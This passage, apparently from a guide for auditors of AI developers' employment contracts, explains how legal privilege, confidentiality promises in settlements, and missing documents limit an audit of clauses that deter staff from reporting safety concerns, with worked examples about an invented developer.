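If a model can read all 900 agreements for less than $100, a company may ask why the auditor should draw a sample at all. The company has a strong case when the aim is to find rare clauses. A model with 80% recall has roughly an 80% chance of catching a clause that appears in only one agreement, provided its wording is no harder to recognise than usual. A random sample of 60 agreements has about a 7% chance of including that agreement. An auditor who can use only one method should use the model.

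But the 80% figure for this company's agreements has to come from people reading a random sample of those the machine passed. Sampling is now a way to check the machine's reading, not a substitute for reading every document. The check is necessary because a machine can repeat the same error across documents, while sampling errors don't repeat in this way. If nine people signed the same oddly worded clause, a model that misreads it will probably pass all nine agreements, and the complete reading will look as thorough as a correct one.

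Both methods start from the list of agreements the auditor has obtained. At the invented developer, neither would find the settlement with P-0733, because the only signed copy was at the company's outside law firm.

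## What legal privilege keeps from the auditor

If the auditor asks the outside law firm for its copy of the settlement with P-0733, the firm may reply that legal privilege covers its files. Courts and most regulators generally can't make a company hand over privileged documents. An outside auditor can't force a company to hand over any document, privileged or not, and uses the privilege rules mainly to judge whether a refusal is fair or evasive.

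### Legal advice and litigation

American law has two separate protections, both defined in Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article V. Privileges* (2023). Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and work-product protection covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The nearest equivalents in English law are legal advice privilege and litigation privilege.

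When a personnel director emails a lawyer to ask whether a lifelong ban on criticism is lawful, the email is privileged even if nobody expects a lawsuit. If a former employee later threatens to sue over the ban, and the lawyer's assistant compiles a chronology for the case, the chronology is work product even if the client never sees it. An American court can order a party to disclose work product if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect the lawyer's opinions about the case.

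Many documents have more than one purpose. Most American appeals courts protect a document that somebody prepared because of the prospect of litigation, even if it also had a business use. English courts are stricter. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that litigation must have been the document's sole or dominant purpose and a "real likelihood" at the time, and that whoever claims the privilege has to prove it.

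### Facts told to a lawyer

Telling a lawyer a fact does not make the fact privileged. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 independent accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed those managers and about 33 other staff. The company reported some of the payments to the SEC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

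The Court protected the employees' answers, even those of junior employees, but held that the privilege extends "only to communications and not to facts". A manager could refuse to reveal what he had told the lawyers about a payment, but he could not refuse to answer questions about the payment itself. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of the employees, and the agency had already interviewed about 25 of them.

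The same rule applies to contracts. At the invented developer, 529 employees signed contracts with a lifelong ban on criticism. The company can withhold an email in which the personnel director gave a lawyer that number, but it can't use the email as a reason to withhold the number.

Auditors can also read too much into the rule. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited that line from *Upjohn* to demand notes from a county lawyer's investigation of her complaint. She could ask witnesses what had happened, but the rule did not entitle her to the lawyer's notes.

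### Which documents are privileged

| Document | Usual position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract, including a separation or settlement agreement | Not privileged | The other party is the worker, not the company's lawyer |
| Handbook or policy issued to staff | Not privileged | The company gave it to its staff as rules to follow |
| Lawyer's comments on a draft | Privileged | They are confidential legal advice |
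| Lawyer's memo on whether a clause is lawful | Privileged | It is confidential legal advice |
| Lawyer's memo on an internal investigation | Usually privileged | It records what staff told the lawyer, or the lawyer's opinion of it |
| Legal department's list of settlements | Uncertain | It depends on the list's purpose and contents |

Where the company keeps a document does not affect whether it is privileged. DLA Piper, writing about an English appeal, notes that attaching an ordinary document to a privileged message does not make the document privileged. Keeping the only signed copy of the settlement with P-0733 at a law firm therefore does not make the settlement privileged, though the confidentiality promised to her may still prevent the auditor from seeing it.

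Business advice is not privileged, even when it comes from a lawyer. Advice from a chatbot may have no protection. According to EDRM, which publishes on electronic evidence, an American judge held in *U.S. v. Heppner* that AI-generated documents were neither privileged nor work product, partly because no lawyer had directed their creation. A personnel manager at an AI developer who asks the company's own model to find risky clauses may create a document that the company can't withhold in court.

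Privilege protects investigation memos less in England than in America. English courts generally limit legal advice privilege to lawyers' communications with people the company authorised to seek or receive the advice. A lawyer's notes of interviews with ordinary engineers may therefore be protected only by litigation privilege, which requires a likely lawsuit.

The list of settlements is the hardest case. In *United States v. Textron* (2009), a federal appeals court considered a company's spreadsheets of disputed tax positions. Faegre Drinker's *The D.C. Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* (2010) describes them as giving the estimated risk of losing each dispute and the money set aside for it. The court held that the spreadsheets were not work product because the company had prepared them to support its accounts. A list of settlements that the finance department uses to set aside money looks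 much like those spreadsheets. A list that outside lawyers compile because ten former employees are threatening to sue together has a better claim to protection.

If the company would have made much the same list even if nobody had been likely to sue, the list is probably an ordinary business record, though the company could still black out a column of legal opinions. Even if the whole list is protected, the names, dates and amounts are facts that the company can supply in a new document.

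### Why companies fear showing documents to an auditor

A company can waive legal privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider. If the company lets an auditor read its lawyers' memo on the lifelong ban, a former employee who sues over the ban may be able to demand the memo too.

A dispute over Superman shows how this can happen. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, represented the heirs of Superman's creators. A lawyer who worked for him took documents from the files and sent them to D.C. Comics, the heirs' opponent. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents after they promised in a letter not to share them outside government unless a law or court order required it. D.C. Comics then demanded everything he had given the prosecutors.

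In *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012), the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled against Toberoff and rejected selective waiver, the theory that a client can show a document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. One other appeals court had accepted the theory in 1978, and nine had rejected it since. The court held that the prosecutors' letter made no difference, because a promise made years later can't have encouraged the client to speak frankly to the lawyer. It also noted that Toberoff had not tried to black out anything privileged.

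OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so this decision matters to them. It would not apply to every case, because state law usually governs privilege in contract lawsuits, even in federal court.

Work-product protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Dow Chemical showed its auditor, Deloitte, two documents about a likely tax dispute after Deloitte said it needed them to give the company's accounts a clean report. The government later demanded the documents from Deloitte. In *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that Dow had not waived protection. Sharing work product waives protection only if the recipient is an adversary or is likely to pass it to one, and Deloitte was neither. The court also listed nine trial-court decisions that had found no waiver in similar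 cases, and two that had found one.

Employment lawyers prepare for disputes with workers and regulators, so an outside auditor of employment contracts would probably not count as an adversary, but a government inspector might. The same opinion describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lost protection for expense reports it had given to the Defense Department's audit agency, because the department was its most likely opponent in a dispute over expenses.

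A court could also see an auditor who plans to publish as a way for documents to reach an adversary. Dow could rely on the accounting profession's duty of confidentiality, but a nonprofit evaluator may have no such duty unless its contract creates one. The contract's wording matters, because the Washington court had previously ruled that a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible", or merely of notice before releasing documents, was not enough.

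None of this helps with ordinary legal advice. Sentelle confirms that voluntary disclosure waives attorney-client privilege, even where it leaves work-product protection intact. A memo on the lifelong ban, written before any dispute, probably has only attorney-client privilege. That makes it among the riskiest documents to share, though it might also be the best evidence of what the company knew about the clause.

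Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that disclosure connected with a pending lawsuit does not waive privilege, and the order then applies in every other federal and state proceeding. An auditor and a company can't get such an order for an audit unconnected with a lawsuit. They can sign an agreement that sharing a memo does not waive privilege, but a former employee who didn't sign it can still argue waiver. Rule 502(a) limits how far a waiver extends to related documents, but only after a disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, so a company that shows one memo to a private auditor can't rely on that rule to protect the rest of the file.

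Even a court order may not fully protect privilege. Uber produced 1.7 million documents under a Rule 502(d) order, but the California trial court that issued the order later ruled that Uber had waived privilege over some of them. This account comes from LCJ, an advocacy group that supports Uber's challenge to the ruling. The U.S. Chamber (2026), which also supports Uber, listed the challenge as pending in August.

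### What privilege is good for

Some companies probably do use their lawyers to hide things, as an auditor may suspect, but privilege can also help staff by making it safer for a company to look for its own bad clauses. Suppose a developer's general counsel wants to know whether any old exit agreement breaks California's SB 53. Somebody has to read them all and write down which ones are worst, and the memo would be excellent evidence for anyone suing the company. If every auditor could demand that memo, the general counsel might ask for the advice by telephone, or not ask at all, and the clauses would stay in force.

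The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Upjohn*. The government had objected that the fear of penalties would make companies consult lawyers anyway. The Court replied that companies' investigations would be shallower and of lower quality without the privilege.

The Court offered no data for this, and a related prediction turned out to be wrong. The court that accepted selective waiver in 1978 worried that companies would otherwise hesitate to hire outside lawyers to investigate them. By 2012 nearly every other court had rejected selective waiver, yet, as O'Scannlain observed, companies were still hiring outside lawyers and cooperating with the government. But ending privilege for legal advice would be a much bigger change, so this is weak evidence that companies would keep seeking advice without privilege.

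The auditor loses fairly little by not reading the company's privileged legal advice, because a lawyer's memo doesn't bind workers. A memo might show that the company knew a clause was unlawful, which matters for deciding blame, but the contracts show who signed the clause.

### Sharing documents under English law

English law makes it easier to show a privileged document to one person, because a limited waiver lets the owner share it in confidence for a stated purpose and still withhold it from others. HSF Kramer (2011) describes a case in which the businessman Boris Berezovsky had shared draft witness statements with an associate. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that he had intended only a very limited waiver and that the associate would have understood this.

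Limited waiver also works with auditors. In *A v B* (2020), a company had given documents to its auditor under a limited waiver, and Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), later demanded them from the auditor. Freshfields (2020) reports that the parties accepted that any privilege had survived. In a case about the retailer Sports Direct, the Court of Appeal held that recipients of such a demand need not hand over privileged documents, as the FRC (2020) acknowledged. But the auditor in *A v B* had to decide objectively whether the documents were privileged and could not rely solely on its client's word, according to *Protecting Client Privilege During UK Regulatory Investigations* (Bullock, Doris and colleagues, 2020). An auditor of employment contracts could face a similar demand, and should therefore keep privileged papers separate from the rest and record why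 each one qualifies.

Baker McKenzie's *Sharing documents with third parties* says that before sharing a document, a company should state in writing that it is sharing it in confidence and not giving up privilege, and specify what the document is for. The recipient should acknowledge this in writing and promise not to pass the document on. This could suit Google DeepMind's British contracts, but Google is an American company, and an American court might not respect a limit that an English court would.

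### Working without the privileged documents

A privilege log lists every document that the company is withholding, with its date, author, recipients, general subject and the protection claimed. The auditor can use it to challenge the withholding of individual documents, but it can take lawyers many hours to prepare. *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (Berman, 2026) says that recent changes to the American court rules emphasise that the two sides can negotiate the form of a log. An auditor could similarly agree to accept one entry for a group of routine emails.

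Privilege logs are often too vague to show whether a document is protected. In its log, Dow described its documents as concerning tax issues related to a partnership. Deloitte had also written a memo of a meeting with Dow's lawyers. The appeals court couldn't tell from the log and a sworn statement whether all of the memo was protected, so it sent the case back for a judge to read the memo in private.

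The company's lawyers can also prepare a new factual schedule that lists the text, dates and number of signers of each template, and the type, date and relevant clauses of each settlement. The schedule need not reveal any legal advice. Because the lawyers decide what to include, they should name the records they used, and the auditor should compare the schedule with the signature log and the payments.

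Redaction works for documents that mix facts with legal advice. It removes context, though, since a blacked-out sentence may explain a date, and a cautious lawyer will black out too much. It helps to give a reason for each redaction, so that an auditor can accept one for personal data and still challenge one for privilege on the same page. Banque Havilland, a Luxembourg bank that the State of Qatar sued in London, marked its redactions "P" for privileged, "I" for irrelevant and confidential, and "DP" for personal data, according to Edwards (2021), in *State of Qatar v Banque Havilland SA & Ors*.

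If the two sides can't agree, a neutral reviewer such as a retired judge can read the disputed documents and tell the auditor only which ones the company should release. This is expensive, and in America showing the documents to a privately hired reviewer may itself waive privilege, because the reviewer, like the auditor, is an outsider. The company could hire the reviewer as its own lawyer, which would probably preserve privilege, but the reviewer would then owe loyalty to the company. This method is best saved for the few documents that could change the audit's conclusion.

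Some companies will prefer to have their lawyers hire the auditor, hoping that privilege will then cover the auditor's work. The auditor may see more this way, but the company may withhold the report. Banque Havilland's lawyers hired the accounting firm PwC to investigate after a news site published a presentation about attacking Qatar's currency and bonds. When Qatar sued, the bank refused to hand over PwC's report. Macfarlanes, the law firm that acted for Qatar, says the bank lost because it had not shown that litigation was the main reason for the investigation. The bank had also wanted to find out how the presentation had leaked and to prepare for its regulator's questions.

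An audit of whether staff can report dangers would have a similar problem, because its main purpose is not to prepare for a lawsuit. The company might still claim that the report is legal advice, and readers could wait years for a court to decide. The auditor should accept this arrangement only if the company promises in writing at the start to publish the findings about clauses and numbers. Legal advice can go in a separate document.

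### A claim over the whole template history

The invented developer's legal department keeps a folder on the history of its four registered British templates, UK-1, UK-2, UK-3 and UK-C1. The auditor asks for the folder to check the version register. The developer replies that the whole folder is privileged, so the auditor asks for a log, which lists 60 items.

| Item | Number | Is it fair to ask again? |
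|---|---|---|
| Templates as sent to workers | 4 | Yes, because workers have already received the text |
| Email telling staff that the company won't enforce UK-2 after they leave | 1 | Yes, for the same reason |
| Personnel director's instruction to recruiters to start using UK-2, copied to a lawyer | 1 | Yes, because it is a business instruction |
| Table of versions and dates, with a column of lawyers' reasons | 1 | Yes, with the column of reasons blacked out |
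| Lawyers' drafts | 31 | No, unless the company sent one to workers |
| Emails containing lawyers' comments | 21 | No, but the auditor should ask what is attached |
| Memo on whether a lifelong ban is lawful | 1 | No |

The auditor asks again for the first seven items. Together they give the text of each registered template, when the company used it and who received it, which is most of the information needed for the register.

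The log's list of recipients also shows that an outside law firm sent one of the 31 drafts to a manager in a small office, who forwarded it to job candidates. The nine identical contracts that matched no registered template come from the same office. The company evidently issued this "draft" to workers, so the auditor asks for it too. Three of the 21 emails have signed contracts attached. The company can withhold the lawyers' comments but should supply any of these contracts the auditor doesn't already have.

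The auditor does not get the memo, so can't learn from it whether the lawyers warned the company about the lifelong ban. The auditor can still ask when the company decided to replace UK-2 and who approved the change, because those are facts.

If the company still refuses to supply the eight items, the auditor can rebuild much of the register from signed copies. The audit report should then state that the company withheld business records by calling them privileged. For the other 52 items, the report need only give their number and type.

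## Confidential settlements and documents that stay unseen

The invented developer may be unable to show the auditor its settlement with P-0733. Privilege doesn't cover the settlement, but the developer probably promised her to keep it secret. Although a company can give up its own privilege, only P-0733 can release the developer from that promise. If she promised secrecy too, the developer can release her from her promise but is still bound by its own.

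Breaking such a promise is a breach of contract, and either side can go to court over it, according to Acas, Britain's public advisory service on workplace disputes. The auditor should therefore first ask who promised what. One clause in Monaco Solicitors' *Settlement agreement template* binds only the worker, who promises not to disclose the terms or how the agreement came about. If nothing else in an agreement binds the company, it can share the agreement, subject to data-protection law. If it still refuses, it is protecting its own confidentiality rather than the worker's.

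### What a typical clause allows

Acas' *Settlement agreement template* requires both sides to keep the agreement's existence and terms confidential, except where the law requires disclosure or when telling immediate family and relevant professional advisers, who must also keep the secret. The template preserves the worker's right to report a crime and to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law.

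American clauses are similar. One in Law Insider's *This Agreement to be Kept Confidential* lets a worker disclose the agreement to his legal or tax adviser, immediate family, a court if he needs to enforce it, and the EEOC or a similar state or local agency.

A safety auditor hired by the company doesn't clearly fit any of these exceptions. No law requires the audit, and AI developers are hiring outside auditors under a voluntary accord. A regulator's subpoena or a court order would count as a legal requirement. In *Llerena v. JB Hanauer & Co* (2002), a New Jersey Superior Court judge had to decide whether to make a company disclose its confidential settlement with a former employee for use in someone else's lawsuit. An auditor can't ask a judge for such an order. Monaco Solicitors' template allows disclosures that a "competent authority" requires, which would not help a government safety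 institute that can only make requests.

The exception for tax advisers doesn't help either, because they see a settlement to work out the tax on it. An exception for a "professional adviser" comes closer, but an auditor's job is to report on the company, not to advise it. Some clauses also name the company's auditors, which a court would probably take to mean the firm that audits the accounts.

Workers often risk more than the company by disclosing a confidential settlement. JD Supra's *Can You Keep a Secret* describes the case of Patrick Snay, a former headmaster who settled an age discrimination suit against a Florida school. The school agreed to pay him $10,000 in back pay and another $80,000, but he would forfeit his share if he revealed even the agreement's existence to anyone except his spouse, lawyers and other professional advisers. He told his daughter, who boasted about it on Facebook,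 and in 2014 an appeals court held that the school didn't have to pay the $80,000.

### Sealed files, mediation and settlement offers

Companies may cite three other kinds of secrecy, which have different limits.

A judge can seal a court file, and a company that reveals what the sealing order covers may be in contempt of court. The auditor should ask for the order, because it may cover only the court's file and not the company's copy of the settlement. Some settlements are in open court files, for example in American wage disputes, where a judge often has to approve the deal. Corporate Compliance Insights' *How to Draft an FLSA-Compliant Settlement Agreement* describes a 2015 case in which a New York federal court rejected a settlement partly because it barred workers from discussing it with anyone but close family, financial advisers and lawyers.

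Confidentiality rules for mediation mainly cover what people say during the negotiations. California's rules are among the strictest, but they don't cover a signed settlement that states it is binding. The parties' own confidentiality agreement may still cover it.

Rule 408 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence stops people from using a settlement, or what they said while negotiating it, in court to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount. It does not forbid anyone from showing a settlement to an auditor, so it is not a reason to withhold one.

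### What the law stops a clause from hiding

Several recent laws limit secrecy clauses, but they mostly free the worker to speak and give an auditor no right to documents.

A new section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996 will ban clauses that hide workplace harassment or discrimination in Britain. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gave September 2027 as the start date. In November 2026 the government brought the change forward to January 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026). The announcement mentions harassment but not discrimination, so part of the section might start later. Victims of crime will also be able to speak to anyone, even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

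The UK government's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026) states that Section 202A will apply only to new agreements, so it won't change settlements that people have already signed. The section also allows "excepted agreements", in which a worker can still validly promise secrecy if certain conditions are met. The government proposed a list of people whom these workers could tell anyway, including the police, lawyers, regulators, doctors, trade union representatives and close family. Auditors are not on the list. Workers could also talk to members of regulated professions, but only to get professional support, so an auditor who belongs to one would still not qualify.

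Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) voids a clause only "in so far as it purports to preclude the worker" from speaking, so the company's own promise of secrecy still binds it. P-0733 might be free to describe how a manager harassed her, but the company still couldn't show anyone her settlement.

A researcher who settled a dispute over a dangerous model has to rely on British whistleblowing law. If an employer's authorised reporting procedure sends workers to someone outside the company, the law treats their reports as made to the employer. A developer could name the auditor in its procedure, which would let workers tell the auditor about a danger regardless of what they had signed. They might not be able to hand over the settlement itself, because its terms may not reveal any wrongdoing.

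American law generally lets the two sides agree to keep a settlement secret, as Proskauer's *Settling Employment Claims* (2018) explains, although a growing number of states limit this. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 doesn't affect settlements, because it covers only clauses that people signed before a sexual harassment or assault dispute arose. In California, when a worker has filed a claim of workplace harassment or discrimination with a court or agency, the settlement can keep the amount secret but not the facts behind the claim. That rule doesn't cover a claim that a company dismissed someone for raising safety concerns. SB 53 may protect that person's right to warn the authorities, but it doesn't give the auditor access to the settlement.

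An American tax rule can help an auditor count settlements. A company can't deduct a sexual harassment settlement that includes an NDA, according to Foley's *Two Can Keep a Secret… If the Contract Holds Up*. A company that follows the rule has to identify those settlements for its tax return, which gives the auditor another list to compare with the legal department's.

### Learning about a settlement without reading all of it

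The auditor can still learn a good deal about a settlement without a full copy. The table ranks the options by how much each proves about a single settlement.

| Rank | What the auditor gets | What it proves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full copy, with the former employee's consent | Everything in the agreement | People who consent may differ from those who don't |
| 2 | Redacted copy | The wording of every visible clause | A hidden definition can change what a clause means |
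| 3 | Certificate from an independent lawyer who read the full text | The lawyer's answers to the auditor's questions | The auditor can't check the lawyer's reading |
| 4 | The secrecy and non-disparagement clauses alone | The wording of those clauses | A deterrent term may be elsewhere |
| 5 | Count of settlements by year and type | How many the auditor hasn't seen | It reveals nothing about the wording |

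To get consent, the company or an outside law firm writes to each former employee and treats silence as a refusal. The letter should explain what the auditor will read and publish, release the person from any promise not to talk to the auditor, and say that refusing has no consequences. The auditor should approve the text, because wording such as "You are under no obligation to reopen this painful matter" will discourage replies.

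Redacted copies and single clauses are less likely to harm the worker, but showing them is still a breach if the company promised to keep the terms secret. A blank template avoids this problem because it is nobody's agreement. The company can supply its standard settlement and state how many people signed it unchanged, which leaves only the negotiated settlements unseen.

An independent lawyer is often the best choice for reviewing old confidential settlements. A law firm that advises the company on whether these settlements are lawful is clearly a professional adviser, so it can usually read them without anyone's consent. Getting the former employees' consent would still be safer. The firm must keep what it reads confidential, so it should report only totals to the auditor. The auditor writes the questions for the firm to answer. A specific question such as "Does any term, read with the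 definitions and any document it refers to, penalise the worker for reporting a danger to a regulator?" is much better than "Are the settlements compliant?"

The law firm that drafted the settlements shouldn't certify them, because it might have to admit its own misconduct. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of England's solicitors' regulator called the improper use of NDAs a "textbook" example of abuse of power. It also quotes an employment barrister who still sees "over-reaching" NDAs in settlements.

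### What the former employee may want to keep private

Former employees can have a real interest in privacy, even though some companies will use it as an excuse. The British government acknowledged in its consultation that workers sometimes want confidentiality themselves. Someone who settled a harassment claim may not want strangers to read about it, and a researcher with a new job may not want to be known for suing their last employer.

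The public also has an interest in these settlements. If one keeps an engineer from warning a regulator about a dangerous model, it affects people who had no say in it. Other staff may also conclude from a colleague's silence that speaking up ends badly.

These interests conflict less than they seem to. A former employee usually wants to keep their name, the settlement amount and the details of the dispute private, and an audit of safety reporting needs none of these. It needs the wording of the clause that restricts the employee, and that clause mostly serves the company. A redacted copy or a lawyer's certificate will often satisfy both sides.

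In a small company, though, the year and the wording may be enough to identify someone. If a former employee refuses to share even a redacted copy, the auditor should accept that and report one more unseen document, because seeing a higher percentage of documents isn't worth exposing someone who relied on a promise of confidentiality. The auditor shouldn't accept a refusal from a company that hasn't asked the former employee.

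### An exception for future auditors

Future settlements can avoid most of this by including an exception for auditors. Workers can negotiate exceptions to their duty of secrecy, as Constangy's *Employees who sue their employers and then settle* explains, using a spouse as an example. An exception for auditors might read:

> Either party may show this agreement to, and discuss it with, an independent auditor who is examining whether the Company's agreements discourage people from reporting concerns, even if the law does not require the audit. The auditor must first promise in writing not to reveal anything that could identify the Employee. Neither party needs the other's permission or has to give notice. The Company may not withhold or reclaim any payment because the Employee spoke to the auditor.

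The exception covers "either party" because an exception for the worker alone would leave the company unable to supply its copy. The words about the law extend it to voluntary audits, and the description of the auditor's task makes clear that it isn't limited to auditors of accounts. "Discuss" lets the worker explain how the company got the signature, such as by setting a short deadline. The last sentence addresses the risk of losing the settlement money, as Snay did. A company that uses excepted agreements in Britain could include the same words, because the government's proposal lets the two sides name additional people the worker may tell.

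Employers might pay less for a settlement that outsiders can read. The British government made a similar argument against letting workers with excepted agreements talk to friends. It feared that employers would be less willing to sign, partly because friends would owe them no duty of confidentiality. An auditor who has promised secrecy would owe them that duty, so employers would probably pay only slightly less.

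### Reporting when some settlements stay unseen

Suppose another developer has a complete list of its 80 settlements. The auditor reads 68 and finds a deterrent clause in three of them. The auditor doesn't see the other 12 because in nine cases the former employee refused or didn't reply, and in three the company wouldn't ask.

As with files missing from a sample, the auditor counts the 12 first as all harmless and then as all having such a clause:

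lowest rate = 3 ÷ 80 = 3.75%

highest rate = (3 + 12) ÷ 80 = 18.75%

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind for missing data around 1990. Unlike a 95% range, they don't depend on chance. If the list is complete and the auditor has read the 68 documents correctly, the true rate must lie within the bounds. If as many as four settlements could be missing from the list, the range widens to between 3 in 84 (3.6%) and 19 in 84 (22.6%).

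The 12 unseen settlements may differ from the 68 the auditor read, because people decided which ones to withhold and the contents may have affected their decisions. Former employees with the harshest clauses have the most to lose by replying, and a company that knows a clause is unlawful has a reason not to ask for consent. The company may prefer to divide 3 by 68 and report 4.4%, but this assumes that the unseen settlements resemble the others. If half of the 12 had a deterrent clause, the true rate would be 9 in 80, or about 11%.

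The error could also go the other way. The nine people who didn't consent may have settled harassment claims that had nothing to do with safety, on standard terms with no deterrent clause. The auditor can't tell which is true from the 68, however carefully they are read.

More evidence about the 12 will narrow the range. Suppose an independent lawyer reads eight of the nine settlements whose signers didn't consent, because the terms of the ninth don't allow disclosure to advisers. The lawyer certifies that one has a deterrent clause and seven don't. Four settlements are still unseen, so the rate is now between 4 in 80 (5%) and 8 in 80 (10%). The report should give both ranges, because the narrower one depends on the lawyer's judgement.

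It should also give the reason each settlement is missing, and its year and type where that wouldn't identify anyone. Readers should know if the three settlements that the company wouldn't ask about all ended disputes with safety researchers, since that may matter more than the percentage.

### When to qualify a conclusion or give none

An auditor of contracts can borrow two responses to missing evidence from ISA 705, an international standard for auditing company accounts. Under it, auditors give a qualified opinion if what they couldn't check might matter but affects only a limited part of the accounts. If it could undermine the accounts as a whole, they decline to give an opinion, which they call a disclaimer.

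The right choice depends on the claim. In the example, the auditor had found three settlements with a deterrent clause before the lawyer's work, so the claim that no settlement has one is false. The claim that fewer than 20% have one is true even if all 12 unseen settlements do. The auditor can state both conclusions without qualification. The claim that fewer than 5% have one could be true or false at that point, so the auditor should decline to judge it. After the lawyer finds a fourth clause, the rate is at least 5%, so the 5% claim is false.

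If none of the 68 settlements had contained a deterrent clause, the right conclusion would be, "None of the 68 settlements we read contains a deterrent clause. We reach no conclusion about the other 12." Shortening this to "we found no deterrent clauses" would be accurate but misleading.

Sometimes the auditor should give no conclusion about settlements. If the company supplies only 20 of the 80 and one of those has a deterrent clause, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.25% to 76.25%. If the company won't reveal how many settlements exist, the auditor can't calculate an upper limit. The auditor should also give no conclusion if the company chose which settlements to withhold and the withheld ones include most of its disputes with safety staff, even if they are a small share of the total. In each case the auditor should still report any deterrent clauses found.

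ISA 705 requires auditors to ask managers to remove any restriction the managers imposed and, if the managers refuse, to raise it with the people who oversee them. At a developer that signed the September accord, those people would naturally be the board committee that evaluates the auditors' reports. The committee can order the company to send the three letters it refused to send, but it can't overrule a former employee who wants privacy.
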